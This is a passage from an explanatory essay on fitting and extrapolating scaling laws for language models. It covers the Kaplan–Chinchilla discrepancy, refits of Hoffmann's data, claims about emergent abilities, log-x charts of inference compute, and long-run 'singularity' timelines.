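Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the causes of the difference using more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced a slope close to Kaplan's, then changed the method step by step. The table gives their results on one of two text datasets, and the results on the other were similar.

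| Method | Slope | R-squared | Best tokens per parameter across the budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

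Leaving out the last layer understates compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the initial period in which training gradually speeds up, was so long that small models needed extra data just to get past it, which made them appear to need more data than they did. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. Correcting the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann's team had blamed, moved the slope by only 0.03.

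All five lines have an R-squared above 0.99, and the 95% interval for the first slope was 0.82 to 0.85, well above 0.5. Neither statistic reveals the problem, because an error that grows steadily across the chart mostly tilts the line instead of bending it. The forecast error then grows as the line is extended beyond the data. Chinchilla used 23,000 times the compute of the largest budget in these experiments, and over that range an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the recommended model size by a factor of 2.7.

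In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reproduced Kaplan's corrected slope without training any models. They used Hoffmann's equation to simulate runs at the sizes Kaplan had used, from about 800 parameters to 1.6 billion, and, like Kaplan, left out the parameters that store the vocabulary. A straight line fitted to the simulated results had a slope close to 0.73. Vocabulary parameters make up much of a small model but little of a large one, so omitting them bends the curve as a shifted origin would. Kaplan's line was therefore roughly correct for small models, but it followed only part of a curve whose slope falls toward 0.5 as models grow.

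Barkeshli and colleagues found the same effect in actual training runs of very shallow models. Leaving out the vocabulary parameters raised the slope to 0.74, with no change to the learning-rate schedule. They suspect that the other factors matter more in deeper models.

### Refitting the Chinchilla data

Hoffmann's team estimated the best split in three ways, and the method that fitted the five-constant equation disagreed with the other two. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the team trained Chinchilla with 20. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. They left out five outliers and refitted the equation to the other 240.

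The refit gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The original fitting program averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it, which made improvements so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding added to the error, because printing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The early stop also explains the team's implausibly narrow interval for the slope, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The team probably had fewer than 500.

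The refit raised the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82, which makes little difference to predicted loss within the range of the data. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the refit and the original equation with unrounded constants both give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla, the refit gives 1.97 and the original gives 1.92. But the two equations differ widely on the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.90 at 20 tokens per parameter, which is 1.9 times Chinchilla's under the original and 36 times under the refit.

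The advice on splitting compute is more stable than the loss forecast, partly because E drops out when calculating the best split. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's main results held despite sizable changes to the parameter counts. Readers often can't check the robustness of other studies' fits. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that many omit details needed to replicate their fits, and that differences in fitting can significantly change the conclusions.

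### Near-equal fits that diverge

The original Chinchilla fit was measurably worse than the refit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that forecasts can differ even more between fits that are almost equally good. They generated ten artificial losses, with 2% noise, for training runs between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, then fitted a power law with a floor. Two fits had a misfit within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest training compute, these fits differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

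This can happen because a high floor with a steep power law and a low floor with a shallow one trace nearly the same curve over a limited range. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei deliberately made this example difficult, so that several different curves would fit well. Its true curve has no floor and consists of two power laws, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33, joined at 1.7 × 10^18 operations.

The fits in this example also extrapolate poorly. At 300 times the largest training compute, all the fits within 1% of the best give losses between 0.12 and 0.24, while the true curve gives 0.045, so these forecasts are too high by a factor of at least 2.7. The equation allows for a floor but not a break, so fitting it to the bend produces a floor that doesn't exist.

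Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real sets of training runs, each with 81 to 149 runs for fitting: Hoffmann's, Meta's for Llama 3, one from Apple and an open set called Delphi. They fitted the five-constant equation from 3,125 starting points, close to the standard procedure, then looked for other values of the constants that fit at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set and 20 tokens per parameter, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

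Some of that spread comes from the fitting procedure rather than from ambiguity in the data. The standard procedure's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so some of the alternatives were better fits that it had missed. More starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. For the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points happened to give a better fit than 3,125. The reported ranges could also be too narrow, because the search for extreme forecasts was incomplete.

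### What a certified search adds

An ordinary fitting program doesn't show how far its result is from the best possible fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei's certified search does, because it rules out whole regions of possible constants at once. They rewrite the equation so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses of the training runs. In a box of possible values, with a minimum and a maximum for each constant, the minimums together give the lowest prediction for each run and the maximums together give the highest. If the predictions for a run lie between 2.0 and 2.2 and its measured loss is 2.5, every curve in the box is at least 12% too low for that run.

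The sum of these unavoidable errors is a lower bound on the misfit for the box. If that bound is higher than the misfit of the best fit found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all near-best fits.

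For the artificial example with three constants, the calculation took about two minutes on 60 processor cores. The search can also certify the best fit for the five-constant equation, but it can't yet certify the range of forecasts at the tight tolerances the real datasets need, so the 14-fold to 146-fold ranges come from ordinary searches. The guarantee applies only to the chosen equation and the measured losses, so it doesn't account for errors from using the wrong equation, as the artificial example shows, or for random variation between training runs.

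A long extrapolation can succeed even when many curves fit the data almost equally well. Delphi's developers fitted their scaling law without seven large runs, the largest of which used about 275 times the compute of the largest fitted run, and reported that the law extrapolated about that far. Held-out runs like these identify which curve is right. Until they are done, quoting a single curve greatly understates the uncertainty.

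### Which measurements matter most

Errors in the smallest and largest runs do the most damage to a forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derive this for a straight line fitted by least squares on a log-log plot. The forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. With K runs, the weight of run j is

1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where u is the logarithm of scale, u* is the target, ū is the average over the runs and S is the sum of the squared distances from that average. The table gives the weights for four equally spaced runs.

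| Run | Forecast one step past the largest run | Forecast three steps past it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Largest | 1 | 1.6 |

If the largest run's loss is 1% too high, the forecast three steps out is 1.6% too high. The same error in the smallest run makes the line too steep and the forecast 1.1% too low.

Small models are also the hardest to train well. Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings at several model sizes. For models with 4 million parameters, about 8% of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28% for models with 134 million. With 4 or 16 settings per size, no scaling law was visible, and an accurate one required 256. Careless tuning is therefore likely to leave the smallest models with losses that are too high and make the forecast too optimistic.

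The derivation assumes that the floor is known, but in practice it isn't, which makes extrapolation harder. Lourie and colleagues fitted the standard equation to several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, up to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it because their floors varied widely.

The choice of floor affected a comparison between pre-norm and post-norm, two versions of the transformer, the usual design for language models. They differ in where they rescale the signals between layers. Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested. On the fitted curves, post-norm eventually overtook it if each version had its own floor, but not if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm, sensibly giving more weight to the comparison near the data and to pre-norm's easier tuning.

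### Power laws and other smooth curves

Barkeshli and colleagues tested the shape of the curve by comparing a power law with a floor to an exponential decay with a floor, each of which has three constants. In their small language models, the power law's mean squared error was 11 times smaller when they varied model size and 53 times smaller when they varied the amount of data. The power law also fit better when they trained models on random walks through a random network, data with no power laws in it. Its error there was about 7 and 24 times smaller, respectively.

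This comparison is good evidence that loss doesn't level off as abruptly as an exponential. But an exponential is easy to outperform over several orders of magnitude, and the comparison doesn't rule out a sum of power laws or a power law with a mild break.

They also question whether one pair of exponents suits all models. On Hoffmann's data, fitting a separate curve for each model size gave one-sixth the squared error of the five-constant equation. The data exponents of these curves were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. Separate curves have far more constants, so they would fit better anyway. A neural network fitted to the same data also nearly halved the error on runs left out at random, which is stronger evidence against the equation. But those runs lay among the fitted ones, so the test measures interpolation, not extrapolation.

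*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested extrapolation with an equation that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. Fitted to an L-shaped part of one grid of runs, the equation reduced the error on the most distant runs by 84% compared with Hoffmann's. With the full grid, the reduction was only 6%, within the margin of error. A better equation seems to help most when the fitted runs cover the grid poorly.

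### Curves with breaks

Some researchers build breaks into the equation. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join power laws smoothly. With one break, their equation is

y = E + A x^(−c) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−gf)

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the part above the floor falls as x^(−c). When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−g), and the part above the floor falls as x^(−(c + g)). The constant f controls how gradual the change is. In the earlier example, where the slope went from −0.30 to −0.20 at 100,000, c = 0.30, g = −0.10, d = 100,000 and f is close to zero. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

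Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their equation can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so they tested it on larger scales that they had left out of the fit. It extrapolated best on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks, while the runner-up did so on 10 and 2. This is a fair test for overfitting, because too many breaks would normally make extrapolation worse. But most of the test curves covered the region around a single break, which favours an equation that includes one.

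For language-model loss, adding a floor to a power law improves the fit more than adding a break does. On the five language-task curves of loss against the amount of training data, a power law without a floor missed the held-out losses by 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a floor reduced the errors to between 0.03% and 0.17%, and the equation with a break had errors between 0.04% and 0.10%. The break brought larger gains on task scores.

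Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the approach to several inputs at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. Their equation has separate terms for the limits set by each input and for the harm done by overfitting or by settings such as a learning rate that is too high. To choose the number of breaks, they set aside some of the larger observed runs, picked the number whose fit best predicted them, and refitted the equation to all the observed runs.

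The new equation extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Hoffmann's equation was not the best on any of them. For the losses of held-out runs of Hoffmann's own models, Hoffmann's equation had an error of 1.7%, compared with 0.4% for the new equation.

They also tested three simplified versions that, with enough breaks, can approximate the same range of curves. If flexibility alone explained the results, the simplified versions should have done about as well, but together they won only 9 image tasks and 1 language task, so the equation's structure seems to matter. The same researchers designed the equation and ran the comparison, so independent tests would be more convincing.

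Neither equation can predict a break far beyond the fitted data. In the 2022 study, models learning to add four-digit numbers began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could extrapolate the later improvement only when the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples, well past the break. The 2026 study used noise-free simulated data to represent unlimited repeated runs, and found that the fitted points still had to come close to a break for the equation to extrapolate past it.

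### What designed training runs can show

Training runs designed as experiments can separate causes that change together in released models. A newer model usually differs from an older one in its data, design and training settings as well as its compute, so a bend in a chart of released models could come from any of these. Porian and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule and so ruled it out as the main cause of the Kaplan-Hoffmann discrepancy, which they could not have done by fitting curves to released models.

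Developers can also vary size and data independently. If every model has 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and both shrinking terms depend only on N. In the refit of Hoffmann's data, the two terms have exponents too similar for a fit to separate them at a fixed ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested this by fitting runs with a fixed ratio and predicting runs with other ratios. The average R-squared of those predictions was 0.78 for Hoffmann's equation and 0.50 for Kaplan's older equation.

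A developer can concentrate compute on the model sizes where errors affect the forecast most. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues calculate how to divide compute between sizes to minimize the forecast's error. In their example with four sizes, the largest models get the most compute but only a few runs, while the smallest get many runs. The second size needs almost no runs because its weight in the forecast is zero. They haven't yet tried this plan in practice.

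Repeated runs can measure the scatter, but the four datasets in *Ambiguous Fits* had only one run for each observation. A developer can test the extrapolation by leaving the largest runs out of the fit and predicting their loss, and can choose how large a gap in scale to test. A forecast for a run 300 times larger than any in the fit is much more credible if the same method has already succeeded over a similar increase in scale, though this test can't detect a break beyond the largest run.

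## Sudden jumps in task scores against scale

Loss can fall smoothly with scale while scores on particular tasks stay near zero and then rise sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

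The evidence for sudden jumps was mostly charts of accuracy against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy typically stays at the level of guessing for several orders of magnitude, then rises sharply. On arithmetic such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 training operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

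A flat stretch in task scores can mislead forecasters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

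Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is correct. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the chance of getting all ten right is its tenth power, which rises from 0.001 to 0.11 and then to 0.60. The second increase in per-token accuracy is half as large as the first, but it raises the score by more than four times as much.

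*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) combines this with a scaling law. If the loss per token is ℓ, the chance of a correct token is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of m correct tokens in a row is e^(−mℓ). The table assumes that ℓ is 1 for a model with 100 million parameters and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of model size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token correct | Ten tokens correct |
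|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.03 | 97% | 73% |

The scoring rule and the log axis both contribute to the apparent jump. The rule causes the slow start, since the one-token score doesn't start slowly over the same range. The log axis makes the slow start visible by giving the step from 100 million to 1 billion parameters a third of the chart's width. On a linear axis, that step would take up less than 1% of the width, and the ten-token curve would seem to rise steeply from the left edge and then level off.

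A log axis can also create an apparent threshold when the scoring rule does not. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* gives the example of a score equal to 25 + 0.3X, where X is model size. Increasing X from 1 to 10 adds 2.7 points, and increasing it from 10 to 100 adds 27, so a straight line on a linear chart appears to rise suddenly on a log-x chart.

The log axis doesn't explain the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, however. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the jump between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis. A straight line through the smaller models' near-zero scores would also be near zero at 13 billion. Wei defends the log axis because developers increase model size by multiples. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

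Small tests make the flat stretch look even flatter. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test. Its measured score is then zero, and the ability seems absent.

### Tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement with size was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

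"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This percentage is weaker evidence without the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. In a more direct test, jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when the same tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

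"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also created jumps on purpose. Small image-processing networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures as they grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff rose suddenly. Scores also jumped when a network had to classify several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every published one, and the paper explicitly leaves open the possibility of real emergent abilities.

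### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei replied that people often want exact answers. An answer of 37 to 15 + 23 is close but of little use. The 2023 essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes the same point about longer tasks, which it compares to jumping a hurdle. An athlete's jump height rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing one metre rises sharply. Reasoning often requires getting many steps right in a row, and people may not know how to divide a task into steps before someone has solved it. A jump can therefore come from the scoring rule and still matter in practice.

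A smoother metric would help forecasters if it predicted when the exact score would rise. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict where the jumps would occur. Wei also pointed out that the loss itself had a large kink on a task of transliterating text from the International Phonetic Alphabet.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against training loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of math word problems), all three models scored close to guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. That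 threshold applies only to their training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

For the two exams, Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they used the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved only towards 0.75, which is the score of a model that assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four options (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). A model can reach that score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about the right ones. This weakens the LaMDA test, because a smoothly improving Brier score need not mean that the ability was improving. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the word problems, so the scoring rule might still explain those jumps.

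Random variation between training runs may also cause sudden jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds (which set the starting values and data order). At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a chart with one run per size could jump if the runs at neighbouring sizes fell into different clusters.

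Suppose the chance of a successful run is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 54% chance that the chart shows one clean switch from failure to success. Repeating each run many times would show a steady rise in the success rate.

The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. They also appeared in 80 retrained versions of a language model with 500 million parameters, only some of which learned to give valid answers to MMLU questions. The addition task also had a real threshold, because successful runs first appeared at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a chart of typical runs would have put the threshold too high.

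*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in task scores but not all, and that it is still an open question which of the others reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### How predictable task scores are

Even without a jump, multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while that of a wrong option rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the model's loss on the correct answer falls, but it now chooses the wrong one.

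In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five families of models. On a science exam, the log probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% after they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score instead did little to restore it.

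*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, had no trend or were too noisy. A smooth S-curve counts as irregular here, so a more flexible curve might predict scores on more of the tasks.

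Small changes in set-up could also reverse a comparison. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster on a question-answering task than models trained on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured loss on computer code. Changing the text used to measure loss moves the points sideways on the chart without changing the models' task scores.

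They also compared the results of two research groups that had used some of the same training data and tasks. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

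Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much more regular results by using one consistent set-up for 130 training runs. For accuracy Q and training compute C, they fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. The ten-token example follows the same kind of law, with parameters in place of compute. Its accuracy is e^(−10ℓ), so −ln Q is 10ℓ, which is a power law whenever ℓ is. The same numbers that seem to jump on a log-x chart of accuracy therefore form a straight line on a log-log plot of −ln Q.

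They fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. An equation with a break had a larger average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

This is good evidence that task scores can be predictable, but over less than one order of magnitude. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance because those scores were too noisy. Their method therefore works once an ability is measurable, but it does not predict when an ability that every small model lacks will appear.

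A more flexible approach is to learn the shape of the curve from other models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the past scores and token-level losses of openly available models. The network's average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped logistic curves.

### Inference compute on log-x charts

Developers can also raise scores by using more compute for inference, when the model answers a question. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published two log-x charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition, one against training compute and one against inference compute. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both.

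In an essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a straight line on a chart of score against the logarithm of compute makes progress look better than it is. Each extra point multiplies the compute by the same factor, so the compute required rises exponentially with the score. At 20 points per order of magnitude, each extra point takes 12% more compute than the last. A straight line on a plot of the logarithm of results against time would instead mean that the results were growing exponentially.

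Brute force, such as trying a problem repeatedly until an attempt succeeds, typically needs exponentially more compute for steady gains in score. Suppose a benchmark has five equal groups of problems, and a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 1 in 10 for the first group, 1 in 100 for the second, and so on down to 1 in 100,000. With 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts per problem, it solves about 15%, 35%, 55% and 75% of them. These scores form an almost perfectly straight line on a log-x chart, even though the model never improves. Ord guessed that o1 was better than brute force but pointed out that the straight line could not show that it was.

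Differences in cost also complicated the comparison between o1 and its successor, o3. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, o3 scored much higher, but its high-compute version used over a thousand times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. By Ord's figures, the high-compute version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. The two systems never ran at the same cost, so the chart did not show how much of the gain came from a better model. Ord (2025) later reported that the estimate for o3's cheaper version had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, which would put the high-compute version at about $30,000.

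One reply is that costs fall quickly. Ord had assumed that they fall fourfold each year, which would cut them a thousandfold in five years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so the same reduction would take three to just over four years. It cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them. By June 2025, Ord had found that the cost of matching the early version of o1 on ARC-AGI had fallen about 50-fold in less than a year, much faster than he had assumed.

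Ord also noted that newer models' curves had mostly shifted left without changing shape. Each further gain in score still required multiplying the cost by the same factor as before, so he would have been more impressed by a steeper curve or a higher plateau. But a shift to the left is valuable to anyone with a fixed budget. If scores rise 20 points for each tenfold increase in cost, a 50-fold shift raises the score at a given cost by 34 points.

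High costs may also be worth paying. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that a $100,000 query could be far more valuable than a $100 one if it solved an open research problem. And if a task that takes a person ten times as long also requires ten times the compute, the AI has not become more expensive relative to the person.

Ord's point is about cost, so rising benchmark scores do not refute it. A benchmark that ignores cost would barely show the problem. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he said he would not be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because of higher spending on inference.

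### A power law from many exponentials

Repeated attempts can also produce a power law across a set of problems, although no single problem follows one. In the 2024 study *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts.

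If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for each of 128 mathematics problems. They found it puzzling that the average over the problems followed a power law.

This happens because problems differ in difficulty. The table compares three individual problems with the average over a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

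| Attempts | Failure rate, p = 0.5 | Failure rate, p = 0.1 | Failure rate, p = 0.01 | Average over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The average failure rate here is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of −1. After k attempts, the remaining failures come mostly from problems with p below about 1/k. With ten times as many attempts, there are about a tenth as many such problems, so the average failure rate falls about tenfold.

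The general derivation is short. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is Bp^(b−1), where B and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so for large k

average failure rate ≈ ∫ B p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp

Substituting u = pk takes k out of the integral:

average failure rate ≈ B k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = B Γ(b) k^(−b)

The last integral, Γ(b), does not depend on k, so the result is a power law with exponent −b. When failures are rare, the negative natural logarithm of the success rate almost equals the failure rate, so it follows the same power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of density near p = 0.

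Their account also explains an exception in a related study of attempts to bypass models' safety training. The failure rate of attempts against one version of Llama 3 fell faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually succeeded against that model, so there were no extremely difficult prompts to slow the decline.

Forecasters can estimate the power-law exponent from the distribution of problem difficulty instead of fitting a line to the average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this by estimating the distribution of p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, including how many problems were too hard to solve in the available attempts. In simulated data, the relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from a least-squares line on a log-log plot.

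The power law cannot continue forever on a finite benchmark. If the hardest problem has a success rate of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the average failure rate starts to fall exponentially after several thousand attempts, and the log-log plot bends downward. If 5% of the problems have a success rate of zero, the line levels off at 5% instead. Either bend could appear just beyond the fitted range, with no change in the model's chance of solving any problem.

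## Charts of long-run history and economic growth

Some trend lines in debates about technology cover all of human history, or even the history of life. To fit such spans onto one page, chart makers often put time on a logarithmic axis, measured backwards from the present or from a chosen future date. Recent centuries then take up far more space than ancient ones. This can make a steady pace look like acceleration, and can also make the Industrial Revolution look like a minor change.

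### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would transform human life. A chart in the book, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events in evolution and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

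*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints the physicist Theodore Modis's list of the 27 milestones behind one version of the chart. The table shows six of them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | 84 million | 61% |
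| Modern humans | 105,700 | 69,900 | 66% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Every gap on the list is between 34% and 90% of the event's age. Each point therefore lies less than half an order of magnitude below the diagonal, where gap and age are equal, while the axes span about nine orders of magnitude.

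On a chart that plots the gap between each event and the next against how long ago the first one happened, no point can lie above the diagonal, because the next event has already happened. The gap after an event 1,000 years ago is at most 1,000 years, and the gap after an event 50 years ago is at most 50. Recent gaps therefore have to be short, whether or not progress has sped up.

This limit alone does not produce a straight line, because the points could lie far below the diagonal. The line also depends on which milestones are chosen. Suppose that an equally important event happened every 100 years for the past 12,800 years, and that a historian lists only eight of the 128 events, those from 12,800, 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gap after each of the first seven is exactly half the event's age, and the last gap runs to the present. The first seven points form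 a straight line with a slope of 1, even though the events happened at a constant rate.

The same happens with any list that covers each order of magnitude of age about equally. If every milestone is r times as old as the one before it, the gap is (1 − r) times the age, so

log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − r)

The slope is 1 whatever the value of r, which affects only the height of the line. In Modis's list, r averages 0.44.

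People may well choose milestones this way without meaning to. Schmidhuber found in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that the intervals between notable events seem to shrink towards zero within the next few decades, but he asked whether this was a by-product of how humans allocate memory to the past. The essay *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) suggests that memories and history books may give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of the past.

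The method used to compile a list can have the same effect. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) sorted 128 suggested milestones into time bins that widen with age, and used the clusters to define 14 main ones. Stone Age events 3,000 years apart can therefore merge into one milestone, while recent events 50 years apart stay separate. Modis considers whether the crowding of recent milestones is a matter of perception, and replies that the most important milestones are unlikely to fade from memory. This reasonably answers the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't address the widening bins.

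### Does the line always point to the present?

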